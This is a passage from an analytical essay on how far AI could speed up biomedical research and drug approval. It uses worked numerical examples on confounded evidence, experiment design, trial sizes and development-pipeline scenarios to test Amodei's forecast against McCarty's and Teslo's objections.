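An AI couldn't solve some of the problems McCarty describes just by reading more papers. In 2024, nobody could reliably predict whether a plant gene would produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. When scientists deleted the Akt1 gene in mice, about 40 per cent died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. One laboratory spent six months tracing a project's repeated failures to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket.

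McCarty wants better tools first, because they would produce the data to train more capable AI, while Amodei expects the AI to invent the tools. Both can happen, and McCarty thinks AI would speed up the work. But if a new instrument takes five years to build and several more to produce enough data, most of Amodei's decade will have passed before AI can learn from that data.

### Two explanations that fit the same data

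A sufficiently intelligent AI could sometimes work out the missing biology from existing data, but the answers to some questions aren't in those data.

Suppose two substances in the blood, H and L, might affect heart attacks. Every existing drug that raises H by 10 units also lowers L by 5, and each of these drugs prevents 20 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. Researchers use this formula:

heart attacks prevented = *a* × rise in H + *b* × fall in L

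For the existing drugs, L always falls by half as much as H rises. The results therefore show only that *a* + *b*/2 = 2, which many pairs of values satisfy.

| Explanation | *a* | *b* | Prevented by existing drugs | Prevented by a new drug that raises H by 10 and leaves L alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only H matters | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Only L matters | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Both matter | 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

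Treating more patients with the old drugs would make the figure of 20 more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Here all the explanations predict the same results, so the odds stay the same however clever the reasoner is. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to change H without changing L.

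Voight and colleagues separated the effect of HDL cholesterol on heart attack risk from that of LDL by studying an inherited variant that raises only HDL. An AI might have thought of using this variant sooner, but it would still have needed genetic and medical data on more than 100,000 people.

An AI that knows a lot of biology would also judge some explanations more likely than others. Suppose a drug succeeds only if five separate judgements are right, such as whether the target matters and whether the drug reaches it. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time on each, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right 33 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, it gets all five right 77 per cent of the time. Both rates are far above today's 6.7 per cent success rate, but still too low to justify skipping the trial. Nobody knows how accurate a future AI would be on biology that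 no one has tested.

### What better reasoning can add

AI can help most directly by choosing experiments that distinguish between explanations. In the example above, researchers would learn nothing about H and L from testing another drug like the old ones, but they could distinguish between all three explanations by testing a drug that raises only H. Amodei also expects AI to design a first round of experiments so that the second round can focus on the key questions.

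Choosing experiments well can save a lot of time when there are many possible explanations. If each two-week experiment rules out half of the remaining possibilities, ten rounds narrow 1,000 explanations to one in 20 weeks. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average, or 19 years. The actual gain would be smaller because real experiments are noisy and rarely split the possibilities in half, and good scientists already avoid testing ideas at random.

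AI can also use data that people have neglected. Separate papers may contain facts that nobody has combined, such as those about feedback in the RAF pathway and growth receptors in bowel cancer. Companies also hold unpublished results from failed drugs, which could be especially useful because published data include too few failures. But an AI can use those results only if the companies share them, and it can't fill in measurements that were never taken.

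New instruments could help more in the long run, because they would supply missing data. Live-seq, a method McCarty describes, draws a tiny amount of fluid from a living cell and reads the RNA in it without killing the cell, so researchers can watch the same cell respond over time. McCarty also estimates that making a common method just 10 per cent faster could save millions of hours a year across more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States. An AI could suggest many such improvements, though people or robots would still have to build and test them.

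More effective drugs would also need smaller trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Suppose 5 per cent of patients recover without treatment. A trial needs about 580 patients in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that raises the recovery rate to 10 per cent, but only about 15 in each group if the drug raises it to 60 per cent.

Such a small trial provides little evidence about safety. If none of the 15 patients on the drug suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 18 per cent. A better drug also doesn't shorten the time spent on contracts or regulatory review, as Teslo objects. AI can find a drug with a very large effect only if the disease has a cause that a drug can remove. Cystic fibrosis has one, but someone with advanced Alzheimer's has already lost many nerve cells.

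### What the proofs in mathematics imply

AI systems have recently proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. This is strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. Proving unsolved theorems is also part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. A system that can follow a long chain of reasoning and connect distantly related results should be useful to biologists too.

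Mathematicians can prove a theorem from their starting assumptions alone, but biologists also need measurements, because nobody can deduce from known facts how much of a protein a particular tumour makes. Particle physics is in some ways a better comparison than mathematics, because it has many theories and little data.

Checking a proof takes much less time and money than checking a claim about patients. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 ideas and one of them is right. If a computer can check each in a minute, it will find the right one within 17 hours. If each check is a three-month mouse experiment and a laboratory can run 100 at a time, the search takes up to two and a half years. Testing all 1,000 in phase 2 trials at $40 million each would cost $40 billion.

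AI is also easier to train when its answers are easy to check. A system can practise on millions of mathematical problems and learn from each marked answer, but no one can run millions of clinical trials to test its predictions about drugs.

Some parts of biology resemble mathematics more than others because they give faster feedback. An AI that predicts which molecules bind to a protein can learn from its mistakes within a day or so, but finding out whether a drug prevents dementia may take a decade. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore a better guide to how fast it will improve at designing molecules than to how fast it will learn which drug targets matter.

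### Three scenarios

AI could speed up early research, raise the success rate in phase 2, or predict patients' responses well enough to replace some trials. To compare these, suppose again that a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them before trials, and that 30 candidates enter trials each year. At today's success rate, two of the 30 win approval.

| Scenario | Years from start to approval | Approvals per year | Main assumption |
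|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 2 | |
| Early research is ten times faster | 8.4 | 2 | Candidates are no better and trials have no spare capacity |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 56% | 12 | 4 | AI can tell which targets matter in patients |
| A simulation picks the candidates and is right 85% of the time | 12 | 9 | It works for new kinds of drug |
| Regulators also accept a single year of human testing | 5 | 9 | Short trials and the simulation together catch the remaining failures |

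Faster early research shortens the time it takes to develop a drug, but by itself it doesn't increase the number of drugs approved each year. That number would rise only if companies could run more trials or used the extra candidates to choose better ones to test.

If a higher phase 2 success rate doubled the number of drugs ready for phase 3, companies would need to run about eight phase 3 trials a year instead of four. If they couldn't run the extra trials, they would save money on failed phase 2 trials but win no more approvals. This scenario assumes that the additional drugs would do as well in phase 3 as today's.

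A good simulation could increase throughput the most. If it correctly identified 85 per cent of good drugs and 85 per cent of bad ones, about 29 per cent of the candidates it selected would be approved. Companies would need about 150 candidates to choose from each year, which faster early research could supply. But a simulation that fits all past drugs can still be wrong about a new one, as the example with H and L shows. BioinvestGPT's wrong forecast for pelacarsen may have been a mistake of this kind.

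A simulation would need to be much more accurate to replace trials than to choose candidates for them. About half of the drugs that enter phase 3 are approved. A simulation used in place of phases 1 and 2 would have to be right more than 93 per cent of the time to match that rate. It would also have to find safe doses and predict rare or delayed harms, for which there are few past cases to learn from.

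Regulators would want to see an AI correctly forecast the results of many trials before they relaxed their requirements. Developers could collect this evidence fairly quickly, because many trials are already under way and new results come out every month. But evidence about harms that take ten years to appear would still take ten years to collect.

None of these scenarios produces ten times as many approvals. With 30 candidates a year, a tenfold increase would require two out of three to succeed, or about 22 per cent if companies could test three times as many. Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on the number of approvals alone, though, because one drug that cures a common cancer would be worth more to patients than ten that each add a few months of life.
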